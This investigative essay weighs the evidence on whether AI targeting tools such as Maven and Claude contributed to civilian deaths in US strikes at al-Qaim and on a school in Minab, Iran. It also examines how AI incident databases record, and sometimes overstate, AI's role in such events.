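The type of target also affects how useful AI would have been. Moore said US forces were looking for "an awful lot" of rocket launchers. These can move, so software that searches new images quickly would help find them. The militias said the bombing hit a headquarters, a logistics base, and artillery and tank positions. The militias are partly integrated into the Iraqi state, so US analysts may have known about such sites for years.

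Nobody has published the intended target of the missile that killed al-Rawi. An American official told the news site Arabi21 that aircraft had also hit a few "dynamic targets", which appeared only as the mission began. If the car was one of them, Maven's role in preparing the original list would be irrelevant.

### "No way of knowing"

Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson for the task force replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore described.

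Both replies could be true, though Airwars considers them apparently contradictory. Investigators who never asked about AI would have found no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says they have not so far covered the technology used to choose targets. If this assessment was similar, its lack of findings is even weaker evidence than the lack of findings in Microsoft's first review.

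The second reply is also strange because 85 was CENTCOM's own count for the whole night. Any strike it acknowledges carrying out that night should be included, except perhaps one that hit a target added late. The spokesperson seems to have thought Moore's 85 covered only the AI-assisted strikes in a larger total.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the reply implies the military is "not keeping a record" of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. She may be right about the software, but the claim is too broad if it covers targeting records in general. The spokesperson also said reviewers had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate, which they could hardly have concluded without some record of both. Dorsey also directs a law clinic that advised Airwars on its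 methods, so she is not entirely independent.

A narrower version of her reading is plausible, in which the military recorded what people checked but not which program first drew their attention to the site. According to CSIS, CENTCOM's Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An analyst could easily have copied a location into a target file without noting which source it came from. Breaking Defense reported that in June 2025, more than a year after al-Rawi died, the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery described its "machine-generated" label for AI products as new. The label also covers products made without human involvement, so it might not appear on a detection that an analyst had checked.

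The other reading is that the records exist and nobody searched them. A December 2023 Pentagon instruction says the department archives accurate data on its operations "to the greatest extent practicable", and lists documenting the causes of civilian harm as one purpose of an assessment. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) says the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided "remains classified". If that is literally true, someone has counted those strikes or could count them.

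The spokesperson may also have lacked access to the right files. Airwars attributes the targeting to a US Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, while the spokesperson represented the task force in the Middle East. If so, "no way of knowing" would mean only that the spokesperson's office could not see the records, and the military might still hold them.

The military most likely has a target file for al-Qaim that nobody checked for signs of Maven, and the file may not contain any. If someone recorded the source of the target, an investigator could still establish whether Maven was involved by requesting the file. If nobody did, she would have to find the analysts and hope that they remember one target out of 85. The same problem could arise on a larger scale in Iran, where the US used Maven in 2026.

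### What the investigators claimed

The investigators' most careful claim, in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), is that al-Rawi was the first civilian killed in a series of airstrikes that the US acknowledged carrying out with AI assistance. The military had acknowledged the use of AI that night and, ten months later, civilian deaths from the bombing, but it has never acknowledged using AI in the strike that killed him.

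Other accounts omit that distinction. Airwars put a question mark in its headline, but a subheading in The Independent's main article refers to an "AI-assisted attack" that killed a civilian. Prospect, a British magazine, later wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" that the strike used AI targeting. Shortening this to "AI killed him" adds the claim that AI contributed to the death, for which there is no direct evidence.

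Even proof that Maven had found the target would not settle that claim. Local sources told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the residential area where he died. If Maven correctly identified a weapons store and a bystander died when the US bombed it, the software contributed to his death in the broad sense, but not through an error.

Both outlets note that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in some conditions, and Airwars gives desert terrain like western Iraq as an example. The figure describes the software's performance in those conditions before a person checks the result. It doesn't show that Maven made a mistake in al-Qaim, and nobody has published the images that analysts used for that target.

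Al-Rawi's death may not have been the first of its kind. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an October 2019 attack near Barisha, Syria, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends were killed. The detail about Maven comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and Barakat had told his story to NPR.

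The evidence that AI contributed is much stronger here than in al-Qaim. If Manson's account is accurate and the vehicle was Barakat's, the commander might not have known about the vehicle without the software. But the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Barakat's friends died more than four years before al-Rawi, who can be called the first only because the military acknowledged his death.

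## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had just begun phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Open-source researchers, news organisations, Airwars, a UN mission and the Pentagon have all investigated the strike. Outsiders showed in less than two weeks that the missiles were American. Whether AI contributed is still unsettled, because the evidence comes almost entirely from anonymous officials and the Pentagon has not released its report.

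### Whose missiles they were

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026), but several kinds of evidence contradicted him.

The best-known video was released by Mehr, an Iranian news agency. The open-source investigation group Bellingcat and the BBC's verification team both worked out where it was filmed and identified the cruise missile in it as a Tomahawk. The US is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. But this missile came down beside the school shortly after the school had been hit, so it was not the one that killed the children.

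Iran's state broadcaster also published photographs of missile fragments. One was an antenna marked with the name of a Colorado manufacturer, and researchers linked the debris to a 2014 US Navy contract for 231 Tomahawks. The chain of custody is poor because Iranian officials collected the fragments and chose which to photograph. They could have picked up real Tomahawk parts elsewhere on the site.

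The pattern of damage makes a stray missile unlikely. Satellite images showed small round holes in the roofs of several buildings, which is typical of precision weapons aimed at each building. Forensic Architecture, a University of London research group that worked with Sky News, calculated that nine strikes landed in about a minute and a half and that the school was the fourth building hit. The US had also published a map of its first-day strikes that marked Minab, and it was attacking southern Iran while Israel concentrated on the north.

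Any one of these pieces of evidence could be misleading, but for all of them to be, each would have to mislead for an unrelated reason. For Trump to be right, an Iranian missile would have to have hit the school during a precise American attack on the buildings around it.

Military investigators soon also concluded, in preliminary findings, that the US was responsible, according to two US officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). This corroborates the outsiders' work well, because the military could check its own launch records and didn't need Mehr's video. The US has still not formally accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars (2026).

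### Why the death tolls differ

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its researchers searched dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to connect siblings, cousins and parents.

Iranian officials first announced 168 deaths. On 9 April Minab's prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 after further investigation, which relied on DNA tests to identify many of the dead. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. An early overcount is not surprising, because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies.

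Airwars adds a name supplied by a government official to its minimum count only after an independent source supports it. Under this rule, the minimum was at one stage 152, four below the prosecutor's total of 156. It has since risen to 157 as researchers found more sources.

Some American figures are higher because they are older. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March, and The Intercept gave at least 175. A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) still used 175 in July, three months after the prosecutor's revision. A CNN story carried by Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, probably because someone mistook the old total of 168 for the number of children.

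### An outdated entry

Satellite images also help explain why the US aimed at a school. In 2013 the building stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By October 2016 a wall divided the school from the rest of the compound, and an outdoor play area appears in publicly available Google Earth images from as early as 2017, years before the strike.

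On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the military's preliminary findings, US Central Command (CENTCOM) had used coordinates based on Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still listed the building as part of the base. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the story, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Times suggested that the data was out of date because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea.

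US officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. That same month, the news site Semafor cited sources who blamed humans, not AI.

Semafor's sources had a good case for human error, since an outdated database entry is a human mistake. But the entry explains only why the building was on a list of possible targets, not why nobody checked it in the days before the attack. Officers might have skipped the check because they trusted a program.

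In June the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst had recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database, so the warning never reached the people who chose targets.

Senator Tim Kaine then asked the Pentagon why nobody had acted on the analyst's concerns. In a letter (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), he wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He attributed the 2019 warning to public reporting, so his letter does not confirm it independently.

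In July CNN reported that the military's intelligence systems had flagged the target's data as out of date, and that users had ignored the warnings. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because the analyst's note concerned one building, whereas a system can automatically flag any old entry without any information about what has changed. If CNN is right, the officers preparing the strike didn't need the note to know that they should recheck the target.

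### Overreliance on Maven

On 18 September Bloomberg News published an account of the Pentagon's unreleased review, citing officials involved in it who described a cascade of preventable failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI, meaning the Maven Smart System. The officials also told Bloomberg that Trump had pressed for an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left planners less time to compile targets.

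Erfan's headline presents one of several causes as the only one, but Bloomberg's account is still the best evidence so far that AI contributed to the deaths. Its sources were involved in the inquiry, so they would know more about its conclusions than officials who had only attended a briefing, as in the Biari case. They were also describing this strike rather than the campaign as a whole.

The account has two weaknesses. Readers cannot see the review's findings on overreliance, which might concern officers who approved Maven's suggestions without opening the file, or commanders who cut the number of analysts because they expected the software to do the work. Officials may also have had reasons to emphasise the software. An officer who skipped a check might prefer a finding about overreliance to one about his own negligence, although the Pentagon has little interest in exaggerating the faults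 of a system it depends on.

Bloomberg repeated the finding in October, when it reported that the Pentagon was holding back the review. That story adds little support, because Bloomberg may have relied on the same officials as before.

### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

There is good evidence that the US used Maven against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them.

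Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

These accounts may describe the same work. If Claude reads intelligence reports and picks out places worth a closer look, one source could call the result a list of points of interest and another a list of suggested targets. If the school was on the list, it would matter a great deal which description was right, because an officer should know that a point of interest still needs investigation but might take a suggested target as nearly ready to strike.

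The figure of 1,000 isn't enough to estimate the probability that Maven suggested the school. An investigator would also need to know how many targets the US struck that day and how many of them came from Maven's list. Even then, the average might not apply to the school, because the building had been in the DIA's data for years, and software may have had more to do with choosing newly detected missile launchers than old fixed sites.

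There has also been a report that Maven recommended the site, but the Pentagon has released no target file or log that would confirm it. If the report is true, "recommended" could mean that Maven identified the building as a military site from recent data, or that it moved an existing DIA entry up a list.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Video, fragments, satellite images, officials' account of the preliminary findings | Very strong, though the US has not formally accepted responsibility |
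| The target data was out of date | Officials' accounts, and satellite images that show when the site changed | Strong |
| The US used Maven in the campaign | Senior US officials | Strong |
| Claude worked with Maven in the campaign | The New York Times and The Decoder | Fairly strong |
| Maven and Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on day one | Earlier press reports | Attributed, with no published record |
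| Overreliance on Maven helped cause this strike | Officials describing an unreleased review | Attributed, from well-placed sources |
| Maven recommended the school | A press report | Unconfirmed |

People who say that AI caused the Minab strike may mean that AI misidentified the school, that AI passed on a human mistake, or that reliance on AI removed the check that would have caught the mistake. These claims need different evidence.

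### Whether AI misidentified the school

There is little evidence that AI misidentified the school, which would mean that a program examined the building, or data about it, and wrongly labelled it a military site. The analyst questioned the label in 2019, so it was in US records by then. Anthropic released its first Claude model in 2023, so Claude can't have created the label. Project Maven did exist in 2019, but the building had once belonged to a naval base, which is enough to explain why the DIA thought it still did.

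Two people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that intelligence had tagged the building as a factory or an arms depot, whereas other reports describe a naval facility. This discrepancy leaves some room for doubt, because if someone changed the label between 2019 and 2026, the change might have come from a program's output. The sources were more likely describing the building's supposed purpose within the base. The DIA entry's edit history would show whether the label changed and who or what changed it.

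### Whether AI passed on a human mistake

It is much more plausible that Maven presented the outdated entry to officers as a current target. Maven combines data from many sources, and the US used it to set priorities for the campaign. Bloomberg's account, in which officers relied too heavily on Maven, also implies that the program handled this target.

That would establish use, but the program's contribution could still range from trivial to decisive. If the naval compound was in a war plan that commanders had approved years earlier, officers would have attacked it anyway, and Maven merely displayed the coordinates. But suppose the DIA's list has 3,000 sites and planners have time to prepare only 1,000 for the first day. If Maven moved the compound from 2,000th place to 200th, it put the school among the first day's targets.

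The ranking is also important because it could affect when the school was hit. The missiles struck on a working day, within hours of the start of the war, before many parents could reach the school. If planners had left the compound until the third day, the school would probably have been empty, because its head had closed it on the morning of the strike. A program that only changed the order of the attacks could therefore have determined whether more than 150 people died, even if the US would eventually have bombed the same building.

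No published evidence shows where the compound stood on any list before or after Maven processed it. Claude's part in this strike is even less clear, because the reports about Claude concern the campaign as a whole.

### Whether reliance on AI removed the check

Bloomberg's account mainly supports the claim that officers relied on Maven instead of a check. Under the procedure described in the Times, old DIA data should have been checked against newer imagery. A recent image would have shown a playground and a separate entrance. CNN's report of ignored warnings also fits this claim, because people who trust a system's output may dismiss a warning about its data.

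Officers who were short of time or staff would also be likely to ignore warnings, and there is evidence of both shortages. Trump's demand for a larger assault left less time for planning. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. By August CENTCOM's own civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to officials cited by The Intercept (2026), though some of that cut may have come after the strike.

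These explanations can all be true, and under the NESS test each could count as a cause. A rushed officer with no civilian harm specialist to call might still have opened a recent image if the software had not made the target look ready. But if the rush alone would have kept anyone from looking, the software made no difference to whether anyone checked.

The formula for comparing rates with and without a system shows how much depends on the human alternative. Suppose that analysts closely examine 10% of old sites when they have Maven and would examine 60% without it. Suppose also that a close examination identifies a converted building 80% of the time. With Maven, the mistake then goes uncaught 92% of the time (100% − 10% × 80%). Without it, the mistake goes uncaught 52% of the time (100% − 60% × 80%). If Maven's only effect was to remove checks, the probability that an uncaught mistake would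 have been caught without Maven is

(92 − 52) / 92 = 43%

So even a program that eliminated five-sixths of the checks would fall short of the balance of probabilities in this example.

The history of the site suggests that 80% may be too high. If Kaine is right that the school was repeatedly revalidated after 2019, the people responsible missed the change each time, even though it was peacetime and they were presumably less rushed. If a close examination would have caught the mistake only 30% of the time, the two rates become 97% and 82%, and the result falls to 15%.

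But the earlier reviews may not have been close examinations. An analyst can revalidate an entry by confirming that the coordinates match the building, without checking what the building is now used for. If planners would have compared the site with recent imagery before an actual attack, the earlier reviews are weak evidence of what they would have found. The Pentagon's investigators could find out whether planners would have made that comparison by asking them what they normally did with old entries before they had Maven.

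Maven could also have contributed by letting planners prepare more targets. If they could have prepared only a third as many sites for the first day without it, the compound might not have been among them. But Trump had made Iran's navy a priority in this war, so a naval base might have been on a shorter list too.

Maven probably passed along the outdated entry, and reliance on Maven quite possibly removed a check that would have saved the school. The published evidence is not enough to show that the school would probably have been spared without the program.

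### Replies from Palantir and Anthropic

Palantir, which makes Maven, has said that it is not responsible for source data and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The outdated entry came from the DIA, so Palantir has a good defence against the accusation that it supplied the wrong information.

That defence doesn't cover how the product handled the information. An integrator decides whether the age of an entry appears beside the target or several menus away, and whether an officer can approve a target without opening a recent image. CNN's report does not establish whether the ignored warnings appeared in Maven or in another intelligence system. If Maven displayed them prominently, Palantir's position would be stronger and the officers' weaker. Palantir's position would be weaker if another program generated the warnings and Maven left them out.

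Palantir's statement that nothing shows its software caused the strike has been harder to defend since September. Bloomberg's account is some evidence that reliance on the software contributed, though it is far from proof and does not establish that the software was defective. The military controls most of the records that could settle the matter, so their absence from public view is little evidence of what the software did.

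Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company does not know exactly how its models were used. The admission is believable because it is awkward for a company to make about a war. It means Anthropic can't credibly rule out a role for Claude in this strike.

To show that Claude was at fault, an investigator would need the text it received and the text it wrote. If the DIA file included the age of the entry and Claude left it out of a summary, Claude would have made the mistake harder to catch. If the file never included the age, Claude may have summarised it faithfully, and the fault would lie with the people who kept the file or decided what Claude should see.

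### The UN mission's finding

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the US had aimed a Tomahawk at the school (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). That finding ruled out an errant missile or incidental damage from a strike next door. Officers could still have aimed at the building believing that it was a naval facility rather than a school.

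The mission's standard of proof was only "reasonable grounds to believe", and some headlines omitted it. YAC News wrote that investigators "conclude" that the US committed war crimes, while CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) kept the standard. CNA also notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

According to Crust News, the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the old entry in the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission held that the US had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. An outsider can infer that the US knew this from evidence that the risk was obvious, and the playground and separate entrances are good evidence of that. The 2019 note and the ignored warnings would strengthen the inference.

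It is harder to say who was aware of the change. The analyst recognised it in 2019, but the officers who approved the strike in 2026 may never have seen the note. A finding that a state acted recklessly can combine what its employees knew in different years and offices, but a prosecutor charging an individual would have to show what that person knew. A record of who dismissed the warnings about old data would be important evidence.

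The passages that Crust News quotes from the mission do not mention AI. The reported finding is based on the site being visibly a school and on the failure to update the data, so it would hold whether or not Maven had ranked the target. It therefore supports the case against the operator but adds little to the case against either company.

The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. But the mission is difficult to dismiss as sympathetic to Tehran, because it also found grounds to believe that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity, and its March report (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026) had examined possible crimes in the government's response to protests.

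### The Pentagon's unreleased report

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March. OPB reported that the investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Those interviews could provide a first-hand account of how officers used Maven on this target, which outsiders lack.

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers said he submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM had held it since, according to a CNN story carried by the American television station KEYT. An official quoted in the Egypt Independent version said more time was needed to examine the events because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That is a reasonable explanation for some delay, given the 2019 note. But CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review,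 and one official told CNN that CENTCOM had "locked down the investigation", according to Crust News.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). He had also promised to make the findings public, but in June RSN's *Pentagon*, a republished news story, reported that the Pentagon might classify them.

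Members of Congress have tried to force the release of the report. In June senators proposed withholding much of the money for Hegseth's travel until he handed over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including this one, according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV. In July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand sent a letter demanding the complete and unredacted investigation, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

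On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. They said it had been nearly finished for months. No release had been reported by early December.

If the Pentagon publishes the report, it may be most likely to redact the most useful details about AI: the history of the DIA entry, what Maven displayed about the site, and how long officers spent on it. A published finding of "overreliance" without those details would confirm Bloomberg's account of the review, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether a person relying less on AI would have noticed the playground.

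## News reports and incident databases

Two public databases listed the Minab strike as an AI event months before Bloomberg described the Pentagon's review. Researchers and policymakers use such databases to find and count cases, so a mistaken attribution in one can spread widely. Human editors write the entries in the AI Incident Database, while language models write those in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

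### Entries written by people

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story, court filing or other document. An editor attaches it to an existing incident or writes a new entry, with a title, a short description and a list of the organisations involved. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that editors record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether each one is true.

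Editors use a loose version of the but-for test to decide whether AI was involved. Even investigators with leaked files and recovered code have struggled to apply that test, and editors often have only press reports.

Editors mark unproved claims with words such as "reportedly", and may state a claim directly once a court or regulator has made a finding. They add later reports that contribute important facts, but rewrite the description only if the new information changes the basic account of the event, the harm or the part AI played. If the evidence no longer supports the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the entry or remove it from the collection of incidents.

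### Entries written by language models

The OECD's monitor starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes only the events the service has tagged with an AI-related concept. According to the OECD's 2025 *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OpenAI models then classified each event as an incident if AI had directly or indirectly led to harm, as a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to harm, and as unrelated otherwise.

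The models also classified each article about the event, and the most common label became the event's label. Another model wrote the event's title and summary from three of the articles, which the system chose by how highly their outlets ranked in their own countries.

The model writes the summary once, when the entry first appears. The monitor keeps adding articles to the entry for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the articles, and its description of the process includes no step for correcting an old summary.

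OECD's *Event Registry data* gives error rates for the classifier that the monitor used until November 2024. The classifier was right 89% of the time when it flagged an AI incident, but only 57% of the time when it labelled the type of harm. These figures measure how accurately the software classified news reports, not whether the reports were true.

Some entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are hard to recognise as harms. In May 2026 it used the label "AI incident" for cameras that had spotted wildfires early, on the grounds that AI had prevented harm. In early December it listed warnings by Bill Gates and the head of MI6 as hazards, and listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice.

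### What each database made of Minab

The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated" in the strike. According to the description, the US used Maven, reportedly combined with Claude, in "the campaign's targeting workflow". Because that claim is about the campaign, it doesn't show that this particular strike passes the database's but-for test.

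The entry is based on two press reports. In a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried, the Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people and attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. The other report is a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing".

The entry's categories leave out the "reportedly" that appears in its text. An automated classification lists "AI" as the main cause and puts the strike under "lack of capability or robustness", which implies that the software failed. A researcher who sorts incidents by cause would see that label without the qualification.

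The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, based on articles from 18 and 19 March, states in its summary that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". "Reportedly" qualifies only which system it was, so the summary presents AI's role in the error as fact. But the explanation below the summary is about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. It concludes that "no direct harm or incident has occurred" and labels the event a hazard.

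The contradiction probably comes from how the monitor builds entries. This one combines six Italian-language articles, and according to the OECD's descriptions, only one of them, an essay on the news site TPI, blamed Claude for the deaths. Three of the others were about possible future harms, so "hazard" was the most common label. The model that wrote the summary was given three articles, apparently including the TPI essay, and apparently took the claim from that essay. On 18 March, the day the essay appeared, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the opposite.

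Neither entry kept up with later reporting. In late August, the AI Incident Database still listed the same two reports as in June. By then CNN had reported that officials ignored warnings about old data for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's report bears directly on whether people or software failed, so under the guide's rules an editor should probably have added it.

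The OECD's March entry has no articles published after 19 March. An earlier OECD entry, *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026), still said in November that the use of AI "directly led to" a missile strike that killed civilians.

The monitor created new entries instead of correcting old ones. At least four other entries refer to the school: OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026).

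| Entry | System named | Part attributed to AI | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 13 March | Project Maven | Recommendations contributed to a mistaken attack | Over 175 |
| OECD, 18 March | "Reportedly Claude" | Caused a targeting error | 165 to 180 |
| OECD, 14 April | Maven | Recommendations led to attacks, including the school bombing | No figure |
| OECD, 2 May | None | A target recognition error "reportedly led to" the deaths | Over 160 |
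| OECD, 9 June | Claude | "Reportedly involved" | Around 120 children |

The lowest death tolls in these entries add up to 620, about four times the 157 people whom Airwars has named. The entries also differ on which system was involved and what it did. The June entry is the most careful, acknowledging "uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude, but it still classifies the strike as an AI incident.

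### From "whether" to "leads to"

On 6 March a local American news site, This Week in Worcester, reported that an AI program had flagged the school using archived intelligence. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* repeated the story and noted that details were limited. Less than two weeks later, the OECD used the title "AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran". The OECD's model may not have processed the earlier stories, but its title states as fact what AI Productivity's title presented as a question. Headlines about the Kargu-2 made the same change.

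A headline can also present AI's role as more certain than the article does. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) called the strike "AI-assisted" in its title, but its first sentence described AI's role as unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his own opinion at a conference.

Repetition can make a weak claim look almost certain. Suppose an investigator starts out 10% confident that AI contributed to a strike. She then reads ten articles, each of which she thinks is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If she treats them as independent, she doubles the odds ten times, from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and ends up 99% confident. But if all ten repeat one anonymous official, she should double the odds only once, which gives 18%. A database entry based on those articles adds no evidence.

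Later evidence may partly support a claim that had little support at first. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. That makes it more likely that Maven contributed, but it doesn't confirm the suggestion in the OECD's March summary that Claude caused the error.

In the last step, a study counts the entries. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. It handles the uncertainty mainly by presenting the results as trends in coverage. Having several entries about the Minab strike distorts these trends little, because the entries reflect how much the press wrote about it. But if someone cited the same counts as the number of times AI had caused harm, one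 disputed strike would count as five incidents.

The OECD seems to have recognised this risk. In May it described the monitor as tracking "incidents and hazards from public sources", but by December it was using a more accurate description, "media discourse monitor". Editors of the AI Incident Database also discuss the problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable.

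### The November outages and the Binance theft

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide flight grounding in the US in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the outages had drawn attention to AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

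These statements came early and from interested parties, so they don't rule AI out. But the suspicion rested mostly on timing, and several large systems will sometimes fail in the same week by chance. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an outage ordinarily counts as an incident only if it does serious harm, however many people it affects. The grounded flights might meet that condition, but nobody has produced evidence that AI grounded them.

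The NSA's outage is a harder case. The Associated Press reported that organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. If the director was right, AI was a remote but-for cause, because the rushed repair would not have happened that week without the discovery. However, a human researcher who found the same flaw could have set off the same rush. Calling this an outage caused by AI would hide the more useful finding that a patch failed.

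There is good evidence that an AI tool was involved in the Binance theft, but how much it mattered is disputed. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools.

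Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element in the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. He is probably right that the attack was mostly conventional, but how new a step was doesn't show whether the theft depended on it. The tool may have been the only way to reach the money, or the thieves may have had an employee's password that would have worked just as well. To find out, an investigator would need the tool's permissions, its log and a list of the other accounts the thieves controlled.

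### Harms that never become entries

Neither database can record an AI incident if nobody knows that AI was involved. The OECD's monitor filters out events without an AI tag before a language model classifies the rest, and the AI Incident Database requires a source that establishes AI's role.

Two years after a strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Airwars and The Independent publicly connected it with AI. Until then, an editor who read only the local posts about his death would have had no reason to add it to a database of AI incidents.

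Harms from routine office decisions are even easier to miss. Oran, the Rotterdam man accused of fraud, had to ask for his file to learn that the city had not picked him through its algorithm. Someone the algorithm did pick might have had to do the same. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms inside private organisations, or in "ordinary administration", may be underrepresented, and prominent companies and English-language reports are probably overrepresented.

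False attributions and missed harms are therefore unlikely to cancel out. A famous chatbot attracts blame even when the evidence is weak, but a secret targeting program may contribute to many deaths without appearing in either database.

### Leads, trends and rates

The databases are most useful for finding cases. An investigator who wants to know where else people have blamed Maven can search for it, open the attached reports and look for their original sources, then interview a witness or request a document. An entry that preserves its sources helps her much more than a confident summary.

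The databases can also show rough trends in reporting. The OECD's monitor grew by about a third between early May and early December, from about 14,650 entries to about 19,660. More harm could explain this, but so could more news about AI or a change in the software that sorts the news. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news. Databases are also hard to compare with one another, because they differ in how they define incidents and harms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out these differences.

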